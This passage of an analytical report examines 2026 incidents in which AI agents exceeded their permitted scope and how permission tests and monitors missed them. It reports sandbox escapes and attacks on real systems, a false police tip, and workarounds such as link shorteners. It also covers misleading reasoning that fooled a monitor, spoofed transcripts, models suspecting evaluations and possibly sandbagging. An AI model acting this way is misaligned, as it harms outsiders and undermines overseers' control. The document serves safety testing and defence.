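Testers should also confirm that each challenge has a solution. Agents that face an impossible task often look for another way to complete it, which makes them more likely to go outside the permitted scope.

The prompt must now state the scope as an instruction. "You do not have internet access" is a claim about the environment, and if it is false, the model may explain away any evidence against it. "You should not access the internet" still applies when the network is open by mistake. It also gives anyone reading the transcript a rule to check the model's actions against.

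It is uncertain how much difference the new wording would have made. Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. When it added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was not a simulation, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Neither experiment tested the new instruction, but together they suggest it would have helped more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5.

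Newer models still need isolation. In a simulated challenge that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic cautions that these rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also right whenever they concluded that the situation was a simulation.

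### Which tripwires would have gone off

The classifier with which Anthropic can now stop a test in real time reliably catches the behaviour in the incident transcripts, according to Anthropic. That is the least one would expect, because the company built it in response to those incidents. Its results with monitors designed for other purposes are more informative:

| | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | Would the monitor that reads transcripts afterwards have flagged the incident? |
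|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably not, since it flagged about 1% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Yes, since it flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Yes, but probably only because the model itself mentioned the harm |

The 7% may be low because the run looked like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, and Anthropic instructs auto mode's classifier not to block the intended work of such exercises. Under that instruction, the classifier was supposed to let attacks through, on the assumption that the targets were fictional.

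The 1% has a different cause. Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. This supports the earlier decision to withhold the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier. But the reasoning helped in the third case, where the harm was hard to recognise from the tool calls and results alone, so removing it everywhere would make such harm harder to detect.

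A network alarm is a simpler tripwire that avoids the dilemma. If the specification permits no outside connections, any outgoing connection is a fault, and the alarm can stop the run without anyone judging what the model was thinking. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed the network logs more thoroughly. The alarm needs a specification without exceptions, because if an environment may contact some outside addresses, somebody has to list them.

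### An audit of training environments

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had done a large audit of a different set of environments, the reinforcement learning environments where its models practise tasks and are rewarded for good results. By spring 2026 the company was producing these faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to the environments in use for about a month and required each one to meet an agreed specification.

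During that month, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments. Some were misconfigured or contained broken tasks, while others let a model earn the reward without doing the task. The company put them back into use only after fixing them, and each had to pass a new review. The 10% covers all these faults, so it isn't an estimate of how many environments had an open network. It does show how many faults can build up in environments already in use.

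The July incidents went unnoticed despite the audit because it left out evaluations. Anthropic writes that its security work that spring had also missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

Some faulty environments also stayed in training longer than they should have because human reviewers dismissed the monitors' alarms as false. Such mistakes distort the recorded error rates and make a monitor look worse than it is, which gives reviewers a reason to dismiss even more alarms. Suppose a monitor flags 100 environments, 80 of them correctly, and the reviewers dismiss the 20 harmless ones along with 20 faulty ones. Then 40% of the alarms will be recorded as false, when only 20% were. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing an alarm. A second person could also re-examine a random sample of the dismissed alarms.

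### A boundary that existed and failed

A different kind of incident prompted Anthropic's review. OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

A connectivity test could have passed in that environment, because an ordinary attempt to reach an outside server might have failed as intended. Such a test shows only that the boundary blocks the connections the script tries. Testing whether the boundary can withstand a capable attacker requires deliberate attempts to break out, which Anthropic now asks its testers to make, but even these find only the flaws that the attacking model can find. Stronger isolation also helps, and Anthropic has moved its high-risk cyber sandboxes to it.

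Transcripts may also be less reliable after such an escape, which makes an independent network log even more important. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found spoofed transcripts among those it examined, about 7% of the total.

### How long detection took

Two other incidents from the same summer involved agents that had deliberately been given internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions beyond the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a maintainer rejected it. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

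AISI had opened the connection so that agents could download tools, but hadn't instructed them not to use it for anything else. A connectivity test that found the internet reachable would have passed, because the specification itself allowed broader access than AISI intended. AISI now plans finer network controls for these exercises and will require a positive justification for granting internet access. If the specification lists the permitted download sites, a connectivity test can check that those sites respond and others don't.

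The other incident affected Services Australia, which runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced at a *Press conference* (2026) that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics website in June and had opened public and non-public files. OpenAI had asked the agent to research a question about medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents released in the Australian parliament. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

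The detection times differ widely:

| | When it happened | When the agent's operator found it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April 2026 | 24 July, about three months after the earliest | Review of old transcripts |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | August, at least six months later | Search for transcripts that the first review had missed |
| AISI | 25–28 July 2026 | 28 July, at most three days later | Alert about unusual outgoing data |
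| OpenAI, Medicare website | 19 June 2026, Australian time | By 12 August, at most 54 days later | Review of old runs |

AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. It was the only one of the three operators to notice the activity as it happened, and it did so from network traffic rather than transcripts. It was also somewhat lucky that the agent was sending data through an anonymity network, which triggered an alert from general security monitoring. Ordinary web traffic might not have stood out. AISI is now introducing live monitoring of each evaluation.

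Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had detected the activity, and nor had Services Australia. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation will examine why Services Australia missed it. All three depended on the operator to find the incident and tell them.

Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations three days after identifying the incidents, but it had still not reached one of them when it published its account. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August but didn't notify Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The notice went to an email address for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours.

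## Actions that no rule forbade, and why tests missed them

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police web page about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. The page described no suspect, and Claude had seen nobody. Unlike the agents in Anthropic's hacking tests, this one was supposed to be online. Anthropic had asked it to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and its instructions didn't forbid submitting a form.

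### Five prohibitions and a false tip

The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the limits that Anthropic had set:

| Claude must never | What happened with the tip |
|---|---|
| Log in | Claude didn't log in |
| Create accounts | Claude created none |
| Enter personal data | Claude left the optional name and contact fields blank |
| Make purchases | Claude bought nothing |
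| Submit anything destructive | The form deleted nothing, but a false tip can waste investigators' time |

These were instructions to a model, so nothing enforced them. But software that enforced all five would probably have let the tip through too. Only the last prohibition could have stopped it, and only if its author had counted false statements as destructive. A tester writing test cases for that prohibition would more likely have tried a form that deletes an account or cancels a booking.

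A monitor that looks for deception might not have helped either. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic interprets the transcript as Claude writing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but says its view may change.

The police website marked the tip as spam, for reasons officials haven't explained, and it never reached the homicide investigators. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic stopped the automated process behind the tip only when it found the tip.

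### Other cases from the same report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, sorts the incidents into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judges that the incidents had minimal real-world impact. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the company describes most of them as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task.

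The failures occur at different points, which affects how to test for them. In one evaluation, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. The written instruction was right, and the model broke it. A negative test could show whether software would have blocked the final click.

Link shorteners are harder to catch. Anthropic limits the length of the addresses some of its fetch tools accept, to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks. A shortened link is within the limit even when the full address is not. A careful tester would try one address just below the limit and one just above it, see the tool accept the first and reject the second, and record two passes. The limit worked as written, but length was only a proxy for what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

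At least one case came from ordinary work. Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the fee while an Anthropic researcher was using the model. Tests that only imitate evaluations would not cover such work. Anthropic also notes that many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. If an agent can finish every task in a test suite, it has little reason to look for a workaround.

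### A permission that covered more than its owner thought

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator, asked Meta's personal agent Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that Muse accepted an offer and sent the buyer Robb's home address. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* gives the times from Robb's screenshots. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 p.m., received an automatic message at 9:27 that read "Yep I'm here!", and left at 9:38. Robb did not learn of the appointment until later that night.

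Robb at first protested that he had approved neither the deal nor the sharing of his address. He then went through the records with Meta's staff, according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. During set-up, Muse had asked whether it could send automatic messages to interested buyers, once or permanently, and Robb had chosen "Allow Always". The messages followed a template containing the pickup address, which he had typed in himself. He had still expected Muse to ask him before accepting a particular offer. Meta said it had found no breach of its privacy controls, and Mint reports that the company will make the permission prompt clearer.

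If the records are accurate, the software stayed within the permission Robb gave it. But he thought he was only allowing it to chat with buyers, and a chat message can also accept an offer or reveal an address. The police form is similar, because permission to submit forms covers anything that can be typed into them. The hypothetical company made the same mistake with its package site, because permission to contact the site covers uploads as well as downloads.

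Meta explains in *Muse Now Available in the UK* (November 2026) that Muse needs the user's approval for every purchase, while for other tasks users can choose whether Muse has to ask and how long the permission lasts. Selling a keyboard isn't a purchase, so even a thorough test of the purchase rule would not have covered this deal. A time limit helps people who forget a permission they gave, but Robb seems to have misunderstood his from the start, and a misunderstood permission can cause trouble on its first day.

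Muse also suggested to a buyer for a different item that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum price he had set, an error Meta acknowledged. A conformance test could have caught this because the minimum was written down. A tester could send an offer below it and check that Muse declines.

After the buyer's visit, Robb told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup, and Muse replied that it would. Robb had not stated this intent before, and he stated it only as an instruction to the model, which is much weaker protection than a setting that software enforces.

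### Why a perfect score is not enough

The two cases illustrate an argument that applies to every conformance test:

1. A conformance test takes its correct answers from the specification.
2. A specification can omit part of the intent or misstate it.
3. Where it does, a system that follows the specification passes the test while doing something the responsible people don't want.
4. So passing every conformance test doesn't show that the system meets the intent.

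A little notation makes the size of the problem clearer. Let I be the set of tool calls that the responsible people want to allow, S the set that the specification allows, and E the set that the running system allows. Conformance tests compare E with S. Their best possible result is that E = S for every call, and the system's remaining mistakes are then

(E \ I) ∪ (I \ E) = (S \ I) ∪ (I \ S).

Perfect enforcement therefore reproduces the mistakes in the specification. The first part, S \ I, contains calls that the specification allows although nobody wants them, such as the false tip. The second, I \ S, contains useful calls that it blocks. People tend to fix wrongly blocked calls because somebody can't do their work and complains, while wrongly allowed calls can remain for years without bothering anyone.

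Conformance tests can make matters worse. For example, a bug in the company's network filter might block uploads to the package site, so that the filter matches the intent better than the specification does. If the suite tests that such an upload succeeds, that test fails, and a conscientious developer fixes the filter, which allows the uploads again.

The responsible people's approval of the specification doesn't refute the second premise, because people can approve a rule without intending everything it covers. Robb also approved his setting. Approving a rule means accepting its wording, and hardly anyone can foresee every call that the wording covers. A company may still treat the written rules as final when it decides who is to blame for an incident. That is a sensible way to divide responsibility between a supplier and a customer, but it doesn't mean that either of them wanted the incident.

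This argument applies only to tests whose expected answers come from the specification S. Answers from other sources could also be wrong, but they can expose a mistake in S. Conformance tests also remain the best way to find faults like Patchwork's, where the software reached the right decisions but failed to carry them out.

### Verification, validation and the oracle problem

Software engineers have long distinguished verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks it against what people need from it. Boehm (1984), in *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*, summed up verification as the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?"

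If somebody fills in the last column of the invented company's table by copying the expected results from the permission rules, the table verifies that the software follows those rules. If somebody who hasn't looked at the rules fills it in by working out what the company would want, the table also validates the rules to some extent. The tests look identical in both cases, so the company should record where each expected result came from.

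Validation needs people, and they judge concrete cases better than general wording. Before saving "Allow Always", Muse could have shown Robb the most far-reaching message the setting permits, one that accepts an offer and gives his address, and asked whether it could send this without checking. The invented company could ask the owner of its network rule whether the agent should be able to upload a file to the package site. She would probably notice the problem at once. People who have to judge hundreds of examples will soon stop reading them, so the difficulty is picking a few revealing calls from an unlimited number.

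This stems from the oracle problem, the difficulty of finding a trustworthy source of correct answers. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, Weyuker (1982) pointed out that testers routinely assume they can tell whether a program's output is right. She called a program non-testable if it has no oracle or if using one would be too difficult in practice. A simple example is a program written to calculate an unknown number, because anyone who had the answer wouldn't need the program.

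*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) sorts oracles by where the correct answer comes from. A specified oracle takes it from a specification, and a derived oracle takes it from other evidence, such as an earlier version of the program or a relation between two runs. Martin and Xie used a derived oracle when they compared altered policies with the originals, as did Deng and colleagues when they compared Approve with Reject. An implicit oracle relies on events that are wrong in almost any program, such as a crash. If none of these is available, a person has to judge whether the result is correct.

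Decoys are the closest thing permission systems have to an implicit oracle, because any use of a fake password is worth investigating, whatever the rules allow. The false tip involved nothing that would stand out in this way, because a submitted form looks the same to the software whether its contents are true or invented.

The person who judges whether an agent should have a permission may not have decided beforehand. Robb may never have considered whether Muse should be able to agree to a sale on its own until it did. Until the person decides, a test can't check whether the system does what they want, and the best expected result is usually that the agent asks.

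### Different authors with the same blind spots

If one team writes both the rules and the tests, anything it overlooks will be missing from both. An obvious remedy is to give the two jobs to different people, hoping they will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested a similar assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Engineers had proposed making critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each result. How much this helps depends on whether the versions fail on different inputs.

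Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each version had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight versions failed on two of those.

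Let pᵢ be the failure rate of version i, and let n be the number of inputs. If the versions failed independently, the expected number of inputs on which at least two fail would be

n(1 − P₀ − P₁),

where P₀ = Π(1 − pᵢ) is the probability that no version fails and P₁ = P₀ Σ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) is the probability that exactly one does. With the measured failure rates this comes to about 126, so joint failures were ten times as common as independence predicts. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. When Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later examined the faults, they found that some programmers had made equivalent mistakes, while others had made quite different ones that happened to cause failures on the same difficult inputs.

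The factor of ten comes from one problem and one group of students, so we can't assume it applies to permission rules. Joint failures were also rare in absolute terms, at about 0.13% of the inputs, and having a second author is still much better than not having one. But permission testing is worse off in one respect, because the students' specification covered the cases they got wrong. If a rule writer and a tester both start from a document that omits form submissions, they can both miss them without making a mistake of their own.

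A tester's overall miss rate doesn't show whether the tester overlooks the same actions as the rule writer. Suppose each overlooks 10 of 100 dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, they will overlook one action in common, on average. If they think alike, they might overlook six in common. The tester's miss rate is 10% either way, but the company is left with six unnoticed gaps instead of one.

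Language models can share blind spots too, especially if the model that writes the tests has read the code. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, had 11 models write tests for correct and faulty programs. Tests written from correct code were 57% more accurate and 24% better at detecting bugs than tests written from faulty code. On code from real projects, tests written from faulty code were 47% worse at detecting bugs, even though faulty code is where good tests are most needed. Similarly, a model that reads a rule allowing all traffic to the package site may write a test that expects an upload to succeed. The company should therefore give the model a description of the agent's purpose but withhold the rules.

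Using a second model from another developer may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. Neither study tested permission rules, and both used models well behind today's best, so the percentages may not apply. But the second study gives little reason to think that better models alone will solve the problem.

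### Expected answers from outsiders

People outside the team who haven't seen the rules can write down what the agent should and shouldn't do. Someone who runs a public tip line, for example, would probably have thought of false tips quickly. Ji and colleagues similarly took the correct answers from the user's request, which is how they noticed the harmful file edits that auto mode exempts from review.

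Outsiders may also have interests that the specification leaves out. The keyboard's buyer couldn't reliably tell which messages came from Robb and which from software, and Robb has since suggested labelling the automatic ones "Sent By Muse". Someone writing tests based only on Robb's wishes would have no reason to check for such a label.

This approach assumes that the outsiders understand the agent's purpose well enough to guess what the company wants. They will sometimes guess wrong and object to actions that the company is happy to allow. So when an outsider's answer conflicts with a rule, the company should refer the conflict to someone responsible who can judge whether the rule is faulty, rather than assume that it is.

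### Held-out attacks

Withholding tests from developers, as Apollo did with some of its attacks on auto mode, prevents them from tuning a system to those tests, but the expected answers still come from the same source. If the invented company derives 200 tests from its rules and hides half from its developers, the hidden tests have the same omissions as the others.

Held-out attacks can expose an omission if the attackers decide for themselves what counts as harm. But they are still trying to make a system do something bad, and nobody was attacking Claude when it sent the tip or Muse when it accepted the offer for the keyboard. To find actions like these, testers also need to give the agent routine, slightly vague assignments and review what it does.

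### Tests of effects

A test can also check what the agent changed in the world, regardless of the rules. For evaluations like the one in July, a suitable requirement would be that the agent changes nothing on anyone else's systems. This one requirement covers the false tip, the government forms and any kind of submission that nobody has thought of. Anthropic could have tested it by pointing the agent at copies of websites and recording every attempt to submit something.

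This remedy is probably the best one for evaluations, because hardly any outside effects are wanted there. It is much less useful for Muse, whose purpose is to cause them. A buyer turning up at Robb's home was the normal result of accepting an offer, and was wrong only because Robb hadn't agreed to it. Someone still has to decide which effects people want.

The tester must also be able to observe the effect. Anthropic could have recorded the outgoing form, but not what the police did with it. Some effects, such as the buyer's bad rating of Robb, appear only after the run ends.

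### Tests made from incidents

Testers can build a test from a real incident without having to imagine the unwanted action. By the time of its October report, Anthropic had added measures to detect and stop such behaviour, and they blocked every reported case when it tested them. Replaying the cases after each update would show whether the protection still works. However, Anthropic already knew these cases when it ran the test, so the result is weak evidence that the measures would stop the next incident.

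How useful such a test is depends on how broadly the company describes the incident. A rule against sending tips to the Philadelphia police would be too narrow to be much use. A rule against all form submissions would stop the tip, but it would also block searches on the many websites whose search boxes are forms. A rule against false statements to public authorities comes closer to the intent, but a classifier would have to judge what is false. Whichever rule the company picks, it should add a harmless search to the test as a positive control.

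A company could also turn other people's incidents into tests when they involve tools like its own. Mint reports that by May 2026 METR had collected as many as 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent. But someone has to notice an incident before it can become a test, and that took 72 days for the police tip. Harm that nobody notices never enters the collection, and it may differ in kind from the harm that does.

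### Refusing whatever no rule mentions

Finally, the permission system can block every call that no rule explicitly allows, as row 11 of the company's table already requires for unknown tools. Mistakes then move from S \ I (calls allowed but not intended) to I \ S (calls intended but blocked), where people notice and report them.

Anthropic has in effect done this with internet access, cutting it off for all internal evaluations until the company can confirm that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch such behaviour. As a result, it has dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. Public benchmarks for web search run on the live internet by default, so the company also loses some comparisons with other developers' models.

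For agents at work, the cost can be considerable. In the comparison by Sharma and colleagues, one of the stricter research systems refused 40% of the legitimate calls. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often an unmentioned call is unwanted and how much damage it does. Let q be the share of unmentioned calls that are unwanted, H the average harm from allowing one of these, and C the average cost of blocking a useful call. Blocking by default is better if

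qH > (1 − q)C, that is, if q > C/(C + H).

If a mistaken block wastes five minutes of a developer's time and an unwanted call takes 40 hours to repair, the threshold is 5/2,405, so the company should block by default if more than about one in 481 unmentioned calls is unwanted. For a tool that can only read public documentation, H is close to zero, and blocking would mostly waste time. The estimate of H should include harm to outsiders, which is easy to leave out because the company doesn't bear it. Most of the potential harm from the false tip would have fallen on the police and the victim's family.

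The calculation assumes that somebody handles the blocked calls sensibly. If each block prompts a tired user who answers "Always", the default achieves little. Refusing unmentioned calls also doesn't fix permissions that are too broad. Robb had explicitly allowed the messages, and the invented company had explicitly allowed its package site. The company has to narrow that permission to allow downloads but block uploads, and add a negative test that tries to publish a harmless package. Row 9 of its table already checks that downloads still work.

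### When the agent suspects a test

Even a test with the right expected answers can mislead if the agent acts differently because it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

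Suppose such a model goes through 1,000 trials without attempting a forbidden call. Wilson's formula gives an upper limit of 3.84/1,003.84, or 0.38%, on the rate of such attempts. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of the trials, only 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and the upper limit for those conditions is 3.84/43.84, or 8.8%. This calculation is pessimistic, because considering that something might be a test is different from believing it. The model may well behave the same whether or not it suspects a test, but the 1,000 trials can't settle that.

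Suspecting a test may not make an agent behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often engage in "metagaming", or reasoning about how they are being assessed. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI suggests that models' beliefs about a test's purpose partly explain the gap. For instance, a model might take a warning as part of a puzzle it is meant to solve. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models even though they understated how often models respected warnings in real use.

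Measurements of whether models suspect a test are also uncertain. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Anthropic also warns that a model could deliberately do worse in a test, perhaps to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. It is also dangerous for a model to mistake a real situation for a test, as in the incidents with the open internet connection, where models treated real companies as part of an exercise.

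A direct test of a fixed rule avoids all this, because the verdict depends on the call, the rules and the settings, not on what a model believes. If the system blocks a script's request to read the password file in CI, it will block the same request from an agent under the same rules and settings, whether the agent is suspicious, unsuspecting or controlled by an attacker.

This doesn't apply to a classifier that is a language model, because a path such as "/tmp/test/fake_password" might influence its verdict. Testers should therefore give files and servers realistic names. An agent's suspicion that it is being tested also affects which calls testers think to include. Many new rows for the company's table will come from watching live agents find ways around a restriction, as Claude did with the link shorteners. If an agent avoids such workarounds whenever it suspects a test, the direct tests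 will still give correct results, but they won't cover the workaround it uses later.
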